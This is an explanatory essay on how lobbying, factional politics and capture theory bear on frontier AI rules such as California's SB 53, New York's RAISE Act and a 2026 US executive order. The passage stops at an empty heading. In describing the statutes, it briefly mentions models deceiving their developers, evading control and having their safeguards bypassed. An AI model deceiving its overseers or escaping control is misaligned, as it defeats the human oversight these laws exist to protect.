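# Whether industry lobbying and government factions determine the content of frontier AI regulation

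## What frontier AI rules contain and who can change them

Frontier AI regulation consists of the statutes, executive orders and codes that governments use to try to control the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A draft US executive order of May 2026 would have let developers give the government up to 90 days of access to such a model before releasing it to other partners. The order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2 cut the maximum to 30 days.

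In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) compared the shelved and signed versions of the order and found that participation was voluntary in both. He reports that prominent technology figures ran an overnight pressure campaign between the two versions. Companies, officials and critics disagree about what such a sequence shows. One account is that industry in effect writes the rules for its own products. Another is that officials who disagree among themselves write the rules, and company pressure matters mainly when it helps one side. Judging between these accounts takes some knowledge of what the rules require and who can change them at each stage.

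### What the rules regulate

Most frontier AI laws identify the models they cover by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California, New York and Illinois set this compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25 and presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold carries systemic risk. A common rule of thumb estimates the count as six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters and about 17 trillion training tokens therefore lands just above 10^26. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities show up only in testing. The amended New York statute, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement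 learning, so a model may cross the threshold after its first training run if the company keeps modifying it.

The three states also filter by revenue, placing their heavier duties only on "large frontier developers", meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The June executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models it covers, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyber operations.

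The main duty in all three states is to publish a safety plan, or "frontier AI framework", that describes how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risk. The statutes define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from the model helping to make weapons, committing serious crimes without human supervision, or evading control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the state's bill, SB 53, prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. But a company's plan can be legally enforced in New York, where the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

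Developers must report certain incidents to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that points to increased catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require disclosure within 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger.

Outside audits are rarer. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the Illinois law of July 2026 as the first in the US to require them. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which is narrower than checking whether the model is safe. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 went further. It proposed compliance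 checks by licensed auditors every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Under the June order, government testing before release remains voluntary, and the order's provisions cannot be used to create any mandatory license or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

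The state laws do little about liability for harm. SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York's act gives injured people no new right to sue, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

Emergency powers let a government stop a model already in use, and they can come from outside AI law. In June 2026 the US government feared that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models developed by Anthropic, and used an export control directive to order the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone on June 12, citing the difficulty of verifying nationality in real time, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The government lifted most of the restrictions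 by the end of the month.

### Six features of stringency

Stringency means how much a rule demands. It can't be expressed as a single number because it has six features: coverage (which models and companies the rule applies to), duties (what they must do), timing (when the rule takes effect), binding force (whether compliance is optional), enforcement (who checks compliance and who can sue) and penalties (what the punishment is for a breach). The table compares the three state laws and the June order on these features.

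| Feature | California | New York, as amended | Illinois | June 2026 executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Models the NSA director designates for their cyber abilities |
| Duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours and a disclosure filing | Similar to New York, plus an annual outside audit | Up to 30 days of government access |
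| Timing | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for disclosure; January 1, 2028 for framework and audit | Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme |
| Binding force | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary for developers |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an office in the financial regulator | Attorney general | None against developers who decline |
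| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

A rule can become stricter in some ways and looser in others, as New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act did when it was amended in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the changes. The amendment removed the annual audit and the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it cut the maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million by 90 percent. It also added the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, a rule that large developers may not operate in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and an office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make further rules.

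A model no longer needs to have cost $100 million in computing to be covered. But a revenue test replaced the spending test, so a laboratory that has raised and spent a great deal while selling little now escapes the main duties. On balance the act became weaker, although its new office may be able to add reporting duties without another vote of the legislature.

### Who can change a text, and when

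A US state bill goes through committee hearings and floor votes in two chambers, and lawmakers can rewrite it at each step. California's SB 53 changed a good deal after the state Senate passed it 37–0. The privacy committee's *SB 53* (2025) records that vote and shows that more amendments were proposed when an Assembly committee took up the bill on July 16, 2025. One text in the version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) would have required independent audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not. A later rewrite replaced a protocol describing testing procedures "in specific detail" with a broader framework, and sent incident reports to the state's emergency office instead of the attorney general. It also added a duty to report on risks from models that companies use only internally, so the late changes added requirements as well as removing them.

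A state governor is what political scientists call a veto point, a person or body able to stop or rewrite a rule alone. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, the year before. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memorandum in which she said the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to amend it. Three months after she signed it, an amended text had replaced the one the legislature first passed.

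A bill can be blocked at more points in Congress than in any state. It must get through committee, win a majority in the House, pass the Senate and normally get the president's signature, and a broad bill needs the approval of several committees. The June 2026 discussion draft, 269 pages long, would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, split it up for that reason. By mid-September, eleven bills had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the floor. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was before a different committee.

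Elections can also lead legislators to revise a bill. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

An executive order needs no vote, so a president can sign one, withdraw it hours before the signing ceremony, or revoke a predecessor's, as Trump did on his first day back in office with President Joe Biden's October 2023 AI order. But an order has limited reach because it directs federal agencies under powers and budgets they already have, and it usually leaves them the details. The June order does not define the models it covers, so much of its practical effect depends on a classified threshold that outsiders cannot inspect.

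In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each adopt amendments. Negotiators from all three then settle a common text in closed talks called trilogues, and both Parliament and the Council must approve it. Four or more states with over 35 percent of the EU's population between them can block a proposal in the Council, so a few large governments can force late changes, as some tried to do with the AI Act. The Act leaves much of its detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice that experts drafted after it became law, and the Commission can adjust the compute threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects.

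Changes to a proposed law are easier to explain when they are made in a legislative committee, because amendments there leave dated versions and often a written analysis. Negotiations with a governor or in a trilogue leave far less of a record, so outsiders must rely on leaks, memoirs and the recollections of people with a stake in how the events are told.

### The people pressing for changes

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models and have most of the duties under the rules. They also know more than any legislature about how the models behave. Investors hold stakes in many AI companies at once, including small ones that may later meet a regulatory threshold. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors that developers use for training, and export rules often matter more to them than safety plans. Lau and colleagues describe months of lobbying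 by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Trade associations represent many firms, so a member can oppose a bill without signing a letter in its own name.

Safety groups lobby as well, sometimes before industry does. The California Legislature's analysis of *SB 53* lists two of them, Encode and the Secure AI Project, among the organizations behind the bill. Officials also have their own aims. A security agency may want early access to models, a governor may want a law that matches a neighboring state's, and a White House adviser may want no new rules at all. When officials in the same government press for different rules, each camp is a faction, and a company's best strategy may be to strengthen the faction that already agrees with it.

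### Influencing, determining and harming

Critics of industry often conflate three claims: that companies influence the rules, that they determine them, and that the public ends up worse off. Companies influenced a rule if their actions made it different from the one the government would have adopted had industry stayed silent. They determined it if the government adopted the rule they wanted and would still have done so had other officials, voters or safety groups pushed harder the other way. The public is worse off if the rule does less good on balance than the one the government would have adopted had industry stayed silent.

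The June order set a window of 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14. If the window would have stayed at 90 days without industry pressure, that pressure moved it 60 of the 76 days those officials sought, which is a great deal of influence over one line of text. But nobody observed what would have happened without the pressure. The president said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" on the US lead over China, and he might have shortened the window without any lobbying. The May draft is evidence of what officials were ready to sign at the time, not necessarily of what they would have signed in the end.

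Even if lobbying did shorten the window, it is harder to argue that lobbying determined the order's content. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, judged the shorter window a "minor win" for the industry in an order otherwise much like its drafts. The government still sets the standard for a covered model, and companies still fear that a voluntary scheme will become mandatory. BGR is a lobbying firm, not a neutral observer, but Lennett's separate comparison of the texts also found them nearly identical.

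Critics disagree about whether the order is too weak or too strong. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who says it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who fears that it gives officials more and more control over AI development. Cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 hurts the public if government testers need the other 60 days to find a dangerous ability. It may do no harm if they can finish in 30, and it could even help if a three-month wait would have kept developers from joining a voluntary scheme.

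New York's amendments raise the same difficulty. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews traces them to a clash between technology industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards, which suggests that the industry had influence. But Hochul complained that the bill was vague, and if she was right, some of the edits may have improved it. The removal of the audit requirement is harder to explain by vagueness, since lawmakers can fix a vague duty by defining it. A weakened draft is therefore not enough to prove regulatory capture, which also requires evidence that the regulated industry caused the change, that the change harmed the public interest, and that the pattern lasts beyond one bill.

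## Theories of political influence and how to test them

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

Most claims of regulatory capture go back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase there. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that the rules then work mainly for its benefit. Only a government can tax the public or forbid a company to trade, so any industry with enough political strength will try to use that power. It may ask for cash, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices.

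Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek barriers to entry rather than cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who then share them. His example was the quota system for imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners might have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to split it with every new refinery.

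Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why voters put up with such schemes. Everyone in a large group enjoys a shared benefit whether or not they helped to win it, so most people leave the work to others. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organizes more easily. The oil quotas cost roughly 200 million Americans about $25 each, too little to make anyone study import policy. Stigler's confidence that producers beat consumers came from Olson's argument, according to ProMarket (2021), the online publication of the university's Stigler Center.

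Frontier AI seems to fit Olson's theory well, because a handful of companies would bear the cost of a safety rule while the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe is spread across the public. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies both theories to technology law and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Olson's theory has more trouble explaining groups such as Encode, which helped to bring forward California's SB 53. Olson allowed that one member who cares enough may pay for a shared benefit alone, so a few committed donors could explain how safety groups exist, but not why they sometimes win.

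Stigler's theory suggests that large AI developers will support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, though such rules could still be good for safety. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, gives the example of drug testing requirements, which established companies can meet far more easily than small ones (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). But the revenue test in the state AI laws spares smaller developers the heavier duties, which seems inconsistent with trying to keep newcomers out. The test also delays a problem that Ball (2025) warns of in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that thresholds based on models alone will in time reach smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

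Stigler noticed that small firms often do better in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. He accepted that some rules hurt an industry, but called them exceptional. An essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of Stigler's article.

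Stigler's evidence was also weaker than his conclusion required. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which competed with the railroads. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances (and so faced less competition from trucks), and where roads were better. Those three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on occupational licensing, gave results that he described as not robust. Both tests compare rules with the interests of the groups they affected, but neither examines how those groups lobbied legislators.

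### Lobbying as help for allies

Political scientists have long found that lobbyists mostly visit legislators who already agree with them. If lobbyists were buying votes, they would spend most of their effort on legislators who were undecided. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, collect several more facts that fit badly with a trade of money for votes. The typical contribution from a political action committee was well under $1,000, and groups with no money to give still got meetings. One careful study of farm bills found that a favorable vote went with only $180 in extra contributions in 1985 and $130 in 1990.

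Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying works by giving resources to allied legislators. A legislator cares about many issues and has too few staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist specializes in one or two and can supply research, draft amendments and reports on who is likely to vote which way. Suppose an office would devote ten hours of staff time to AI this month. If a lobbyist hands over five hours' worth of finished research, the office will spend most of the time saved on other issues, such as health care or crop prices. But if the lobbyist does an hour of work for every hour the staff put in, each staff hour produces two hours' worth of work on AI and only one on any other issue. Hall and Deardorff compare this second arrangement to a matching grant, and they expect it to pull the office's effort towards the lobbyist's issue.

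Lobbyists should therefore help their strongest allies most, especially committee leaders, who can get more done with the same assistance, and should seldom lobby opponents or the undecided. On AI, companies would work with officials who already doubt the need for rules, and safety groups would work with the sponsors of safety bills. Neither side would need to change anyone's mind. For example, a senator who opposed mandatory audits before any lobbying may still have needed a company's lawyers to write the amendment that removed them.

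Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' preferences, but think the conditions for this are uncommon. Other researchers have found that groups lobby undecided legislators as well as allies, so the theory describes at most a tendency. Researchers have nevertheless applied it well beyond voting. Hall and Miler (2008) use it to explain why busy legislators take the trouble to challenge regulatory agencies, and Serlin and You (2026) compare it with the vote-buying account in trade policy, where the idea of an exchange between lobbyists and politicians has been most popular.

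### Inattentive voters and divided officials

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, thinks business influence depends mostly on whether voters are watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) compared the politics of corporate takeovers, which few voters follow, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers largely got the rules they wanted, which he attributes to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference rather than to campaign donations. They had less success on executive pay, which does anger voters. In the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

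On this view, companies should win arguments about compute thresholds and audit schedules in ordinary months and lose some of them after a serious incident. But public attention can be too general to settle details. A public that demands action on AI may be satisfied with any law with "safety" in its title, leaving the definitions to the people who were already involved. Salience also shifts, because campaigners try to raise it and companies often prefer to keep it low. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, a commentary on a journal's special issue about business power in a noisier era, Culpepper (2021) concluded that business had changed in the decade since his book, but that quiet lobbying seemed to be thriving.

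All of these theories treat government mainly as something that outsiders act upon. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison instead looked inside government. He offered three ways of explaining what a government does, and the third treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials who hold different posts, see different sides of a problem and have different amounts of power. Officials' views often follow from their jobs, so a defense department and a commerce department may disagree regardless of who runs them. The final decision can be one that none of the officials would have chosen alone.

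If Allison is right, an AI rule should change when officials change jobs or a new department joins the talks, even if companies keep asking for the same things. The text should also show signs of compromise, such as a strict duty with a weak enforcer. Stephen Krasner objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that a president chooses the senior officials and decides whom to listen to, so explaining policy by bureaucratic bargaining can excuse the president. His objection matters most for executive orders, because the president alone signs them.

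Allison's theory also combines easily with Hall and Deardorff's. A company that supplies one faction with arguments and draft text is subsidizing an ally, and the subsidy matters most when the two factions are evenly matched.

### A model of the trade between money and welfare

The idea that politicians exchange policy for money has a standard mathematical form. In the model of Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection for Sale*, industries offer contributions that depend on which policy the government adopts. The government then chooses the policy x that maximizes

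a·W(x) + C(x)

where W is public welfare, C is the total of contributions and a is the weight on welfare. With a = 2, for example, the government wants at least two dollars in contributions for every dollar of welfare it gives up.

Take an invented case in which the government must decide how many days, x, it may test a frontier model before release. Let W = −(x − 60)²/100, so that 60 days is best for the public. A shorter review misses dangers, and a longer one holds up useful products for little gain. Each day costs the industry one unit of money, so a review of x days costs it x. The government and the industry together do best at the length that maximizes

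−a(x − 60)²/100 − x

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives −a(x − 60)/50 − 1 = 0, so x = 60 − 50/a. A government with a = 2 chooses 35 days, and one with a = 5 chooses 50.

| Weight on welfare, a | Days of review | Loss to the public | Least the government would accept | Most the industry would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 35 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
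| 49 | 59 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |

Even a government that cares a great deal about welfare shortens the review a little, because cutting the first day harms the public by only a hundredth of a unit and saves the industry a whole unit. Each further day cut does more harm than the last, until the industry would have to pay more for the next cut than it would save.

The last row of the table uses an estimate from real trade policy. Goldberg and Maggi's *Protection for Sale* (1999) fitted the model to American non-tariff import barriers from 1983 and estimated a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, a ratio of 49 to 1. Their 1997 working paper had put the ratio between 50 and 88. If the same weights held for AI, contributions would shorten the review by about one day.

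The estimate covers only contributions, so it doesn't show that industry hardly matters. Companies also provide expertise, help with drafting and threaten to leave. The test may be weak too. In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) simulated a simpler world in which organized industries receive protection when imports surge, and the usual method still produced estimates that seemed to support Grossman and Helpman.

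The basic model also treats each industry as a single actor. The economist Matilde Bombardini built a version in which individual firms decide whether to lobby and how much to give. This version is closer to frontier AI, where a developer that already tests its models for two months loses little from a 60-day testing rule and may even want its rivals held to it.

An opposing lobby also changes the result. Suppose a safety group will pay 0.4 units for each day kept in the review. The net pressure for a shorter review falls from 1 unit a day to 0.6, and at a = 2 the review lengthens from 35 days to 45. If the group matched the industry's 1 unit a day, the review would return to 60 days, with both sides still paying. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman develop the general theory of several lobbies competing to influence one government in *Common Agency and Coordination*.

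Their theory still assumes one government with one set of preferences. Song (2008), in a paper also titled *Protection for Sale*, objects that the original model ignores the legislative process, in which the executive proposes a trade deal and Congress ratifies it. If one official in the invented case has a = 2 and another has a = 5, the formula gives 35 days for the first and 50 for the second, but it doesn't determine which of them gets to decide, the question Allison cared about.

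A more basic difficulty is that researchers can't tell from a 35-day review which process produced it. A government that took contributions and had a = 2 would choose 35 days, but so would one that took no money and believed 35 days was best for the public.

### Telling influence from agreement

Companies can get what they asked for without having caused it. Officials may have agreed with them from the start, or both may have reacted to the same event. Firms may also ask only for what they expect to get, which makes them look more powerful than they are. Their influence can just as easily be underestimated. A company that gets half of what it asked for may have changed the rule a great deal, and officials may never propose a strict rule because they expect a fight. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this power to keep proposals from being made in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Comparing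 drafts with the final text can't detect it, because the strict rule was never drafted.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss tried to raise the standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which they edited. Their definition of capture requires intent by the industry, as well as causation, harm and persistence. In his chapter on detecting capture, Carpenter requires anyone alleging it to give an account of the public interest that others could dispute with evidence, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

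New York's removal of the annual audit from its RAISE Act shows how demanding these requirements are. A critic would first have to argue that audits find enough problems to justify their cost. The removal meets the second requirement only if that argument succeeds, because only then does it count as a move away from the public interest. For the third, the critic would need evidence of who asked for the removal and why the governor's office agreed.

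Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Under weak capture, the rule still does more good than harm, but less good than it should. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry succeeds in weakening regulation, whereas Stigler described industries using regulation to keep rivals out. People who accuse AI companies of capture may mean either corrosive capture or Stigler's kind, and the evidence for the two differs. A company that wants a licensing regime would fit Stigler's kind, while one that wants no rules would fit corrosive capture.

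Preference attainment, one of three common ways researchers look for influence, compares what each group wanted with what the final rule contains. For example, a researcher could compare the access window in the June 2026 executive order with the one some industry officials wanted. The method works across hundreds of cases and allows comparison between winners and losers, but it doesn't separate influence from luck. It also depends on choosing the right starting point, because a group that opens with an extreme demand will seem to have failed when it gets something reasonable.

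Process tracing follows a single decision through its drafts, meetings and letters. This can rule out some explanations. For example, if a clause was removed before any company had seen it, company objections to its wording can't be the reason. If a company's suggested paragraph appears word for word in the next draft, that strongly suggests the company influenced the text, but under Hall and Deardorff's theory the legislator may have already wanted the change and asked the company to write it. The method suits the few AI laws that exist, though it can't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

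Interviews can reveal conversations that left no written record. But lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress clients, and officials have strong reason to say they made up their own minds. Interviews are most useful when someone admits something against their interest, or when people from opposing camps give the same account of a meeting.

### What studies of lobbying have found

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the largest study of lobbying in Washington, found little connection between money and victory. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked a random sample of lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, then followed the resulting 98 issues for four years from 1999, conducting more than 300 interviews. Policy did not change on about 60 percent of the issues. The side with more resources won only about half the time, and having senior officials as allies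 predicted success better.

The authors' explanation leaves room for money to matter. Rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, so resources are less lopsided between sides than between individual groups. Existing policy also reflects the results of earlier fights, which the better-funded side may have won. For frontier AI, most places started with no specific law, so a company that wanted none had only to prevent change.

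In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 proposed policy changes from national opinion surveys between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. The views of high earners and the positions of organized interest groups both predicted adoption. Once they accounted for these, the views of people with middle incomes made almost no difference.

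Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The rich got their way on 53 percent of those and the middle class on 47 percent. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that the original method underestimates the influence of ordinary citizens. These objections weaken the claim about the rich more than the finding on interest groups. But that finding is based on measuring preference attainment, so it has all the weaknesses of that method, and Gilens and Page's full model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

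Influence can be studied more closely in agency rules, because US agencies normally publish a proposal, collect written comments and then issue a final version. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) covers more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and compares what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between proposal and final text. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction that business commenters asked for, but did not do the same for other commenters. This design is better than comparing comments with the final rule alone, because the proposal shows the agency's position before the comments came in. It still can't rule out that private conversations influenced the changes, or that business comments were more useful.

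A newer study by Love suggests that agencies respond to comments less than they appear to. The study, described in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), covered 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a public comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they do so to prepare for lawsuits. Counting citations would therefore overstate the influence of business. Love's figures and the Yackees' are compatible, because agencies could ignore most individual points and still favor business in the changes they do make. Neither study provides much evidence about frontier AI statutes, which legislators and governors wrote without this comment process.

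The European evidence includes more losses for companies. Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall studied 70 legislative proposals from the European Commission in *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015). They recorded where interest groups and the EU institutions stood on each disputed issue and measured how far the outcome moved towards or away from each group's position. Business did worse than citizen groups. It was usually defending existing policy against a Commission and a Parliament that both wanted more regulation, so almost any new law moved policy away from what it wanted. Companies did better on proposals that caused little conflict among interest groups and on those where the Parliament had less power over the text.

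## Lobbying, expert information and access to officials

Companies gain influence over regulation by paying for lobbyists, lawyers and policy researchers, who meet with officials and bring draft text, cost estimates and claims about what the technology can do. An official who can't check those claims may still rely on them, sometimes only because nobody else has offered an alternative before the deadline.

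Lobbying can change a rule even if nobody bribes or misleads anyone, because officials may depend on companies for expert information. Suppose a developer tells a White House adviser that its engineers can test a new model for dangerous cyber abilities in two weeks, so a 30-day government review wastes time. The company may well be right, but to check, the adviser needs people who have run such tests on a model of that size. Without them, the adviser has to take the company's word, ask a rival or guess.

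### What companies spend

Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying in Washington at a record $130 million in 2025. The table lists the latest quarterly federal lobbying spending for six companies. The amounts for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Meta's comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other two come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

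| Company | Federal lobbying | Quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | April–June |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | April–June |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July–September |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July–September |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July–September |

Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for these six companies in the second quarter, 111 of them for Alphabet. The older companies also lobby on many subjects besides AI, including children's online safety, so their totals overstate what they spend on frontier AI rules.

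Chip makers and investors are newer to lobbying. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae, although *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives $4.9 million for the increased budget. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent only $120,000 in the third quarter of 2023, when it first registered to lobby. It is now among the ten technology companies that spend the most on lobbying, according to the DeepLearning.AI article.

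Even recent totals are uncertain. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts third-quarter spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in the table total $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. Nvidia uses a tax-code definition of lobbying, which can include state lobbying and appeals to the public, while the other two use the federal lobbying law's definition. This difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why the stated total is higher than the sum of the three amounts.

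In the EU, the technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying, according to a 2025 analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. They added up the annual lobbying costs declared by the 733 companies and associations with digital interests that they found in the EU's transparency register. Their total for 2023 was €113 million. Organizations estimate their own costs and report them in bands, so the sum is approximate. It also covers lobbying on every digital law, and the register doesn't show how much was spent on the AI Act. The same groups object that developers had privileged access to the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

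### What the filings leave out

US lobbying filings list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on and the parts of government it contacted. Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI reported discussing cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. But filers don't have to name the officials they met, the clause they discussed or the change they wanted. Listing a subject doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a given provision, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

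Issue One claims that Meta tried to add legal immunity for its industry to the Kids Online Safety Act. A lobbying filing that lists this bill would look the same if Meta had instead asked for tougher duties.

Federal lobbying filings leave out some contact between companies and officials. Someone who spends less than 20 percent of their working time lobbying for a company doesn't count as its lobbyist, so a chief executive can talk to the president without registering. Issue One reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen have seats on a White House advisory council on AI. The federal filings also leave out state lobbying, which is a larger omission because California, New York and Illinois have written the binding frontier safety laws. Election spending appears in separate reports.

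The lobbying totals do not separate spending in favor of rules from spending against them, and POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight. Critics sometimes treat the totals as money spent against regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

It is also hard to tell whether lobbying spending changes policy. The DeepLearning.AI article observes that recent national policy mirrored the interests of the biggest spenders. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state regulation of AI, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at limiting it. The order matched what the companies wanted, which is preference attainment, but Trump may have wanted it anyway. Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, but in June the government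 issued the export directive that took two of the company's models offline.

Lobbying can also rise because policy has changed. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists federal rules on releasing new models among the main subjects of lobbying after that directive. Companies have good reason to hire more lobbyists when they face a serious threat from government, so high spending may be a sign that a company is losing a policy dispute.

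### How experts describe the channels

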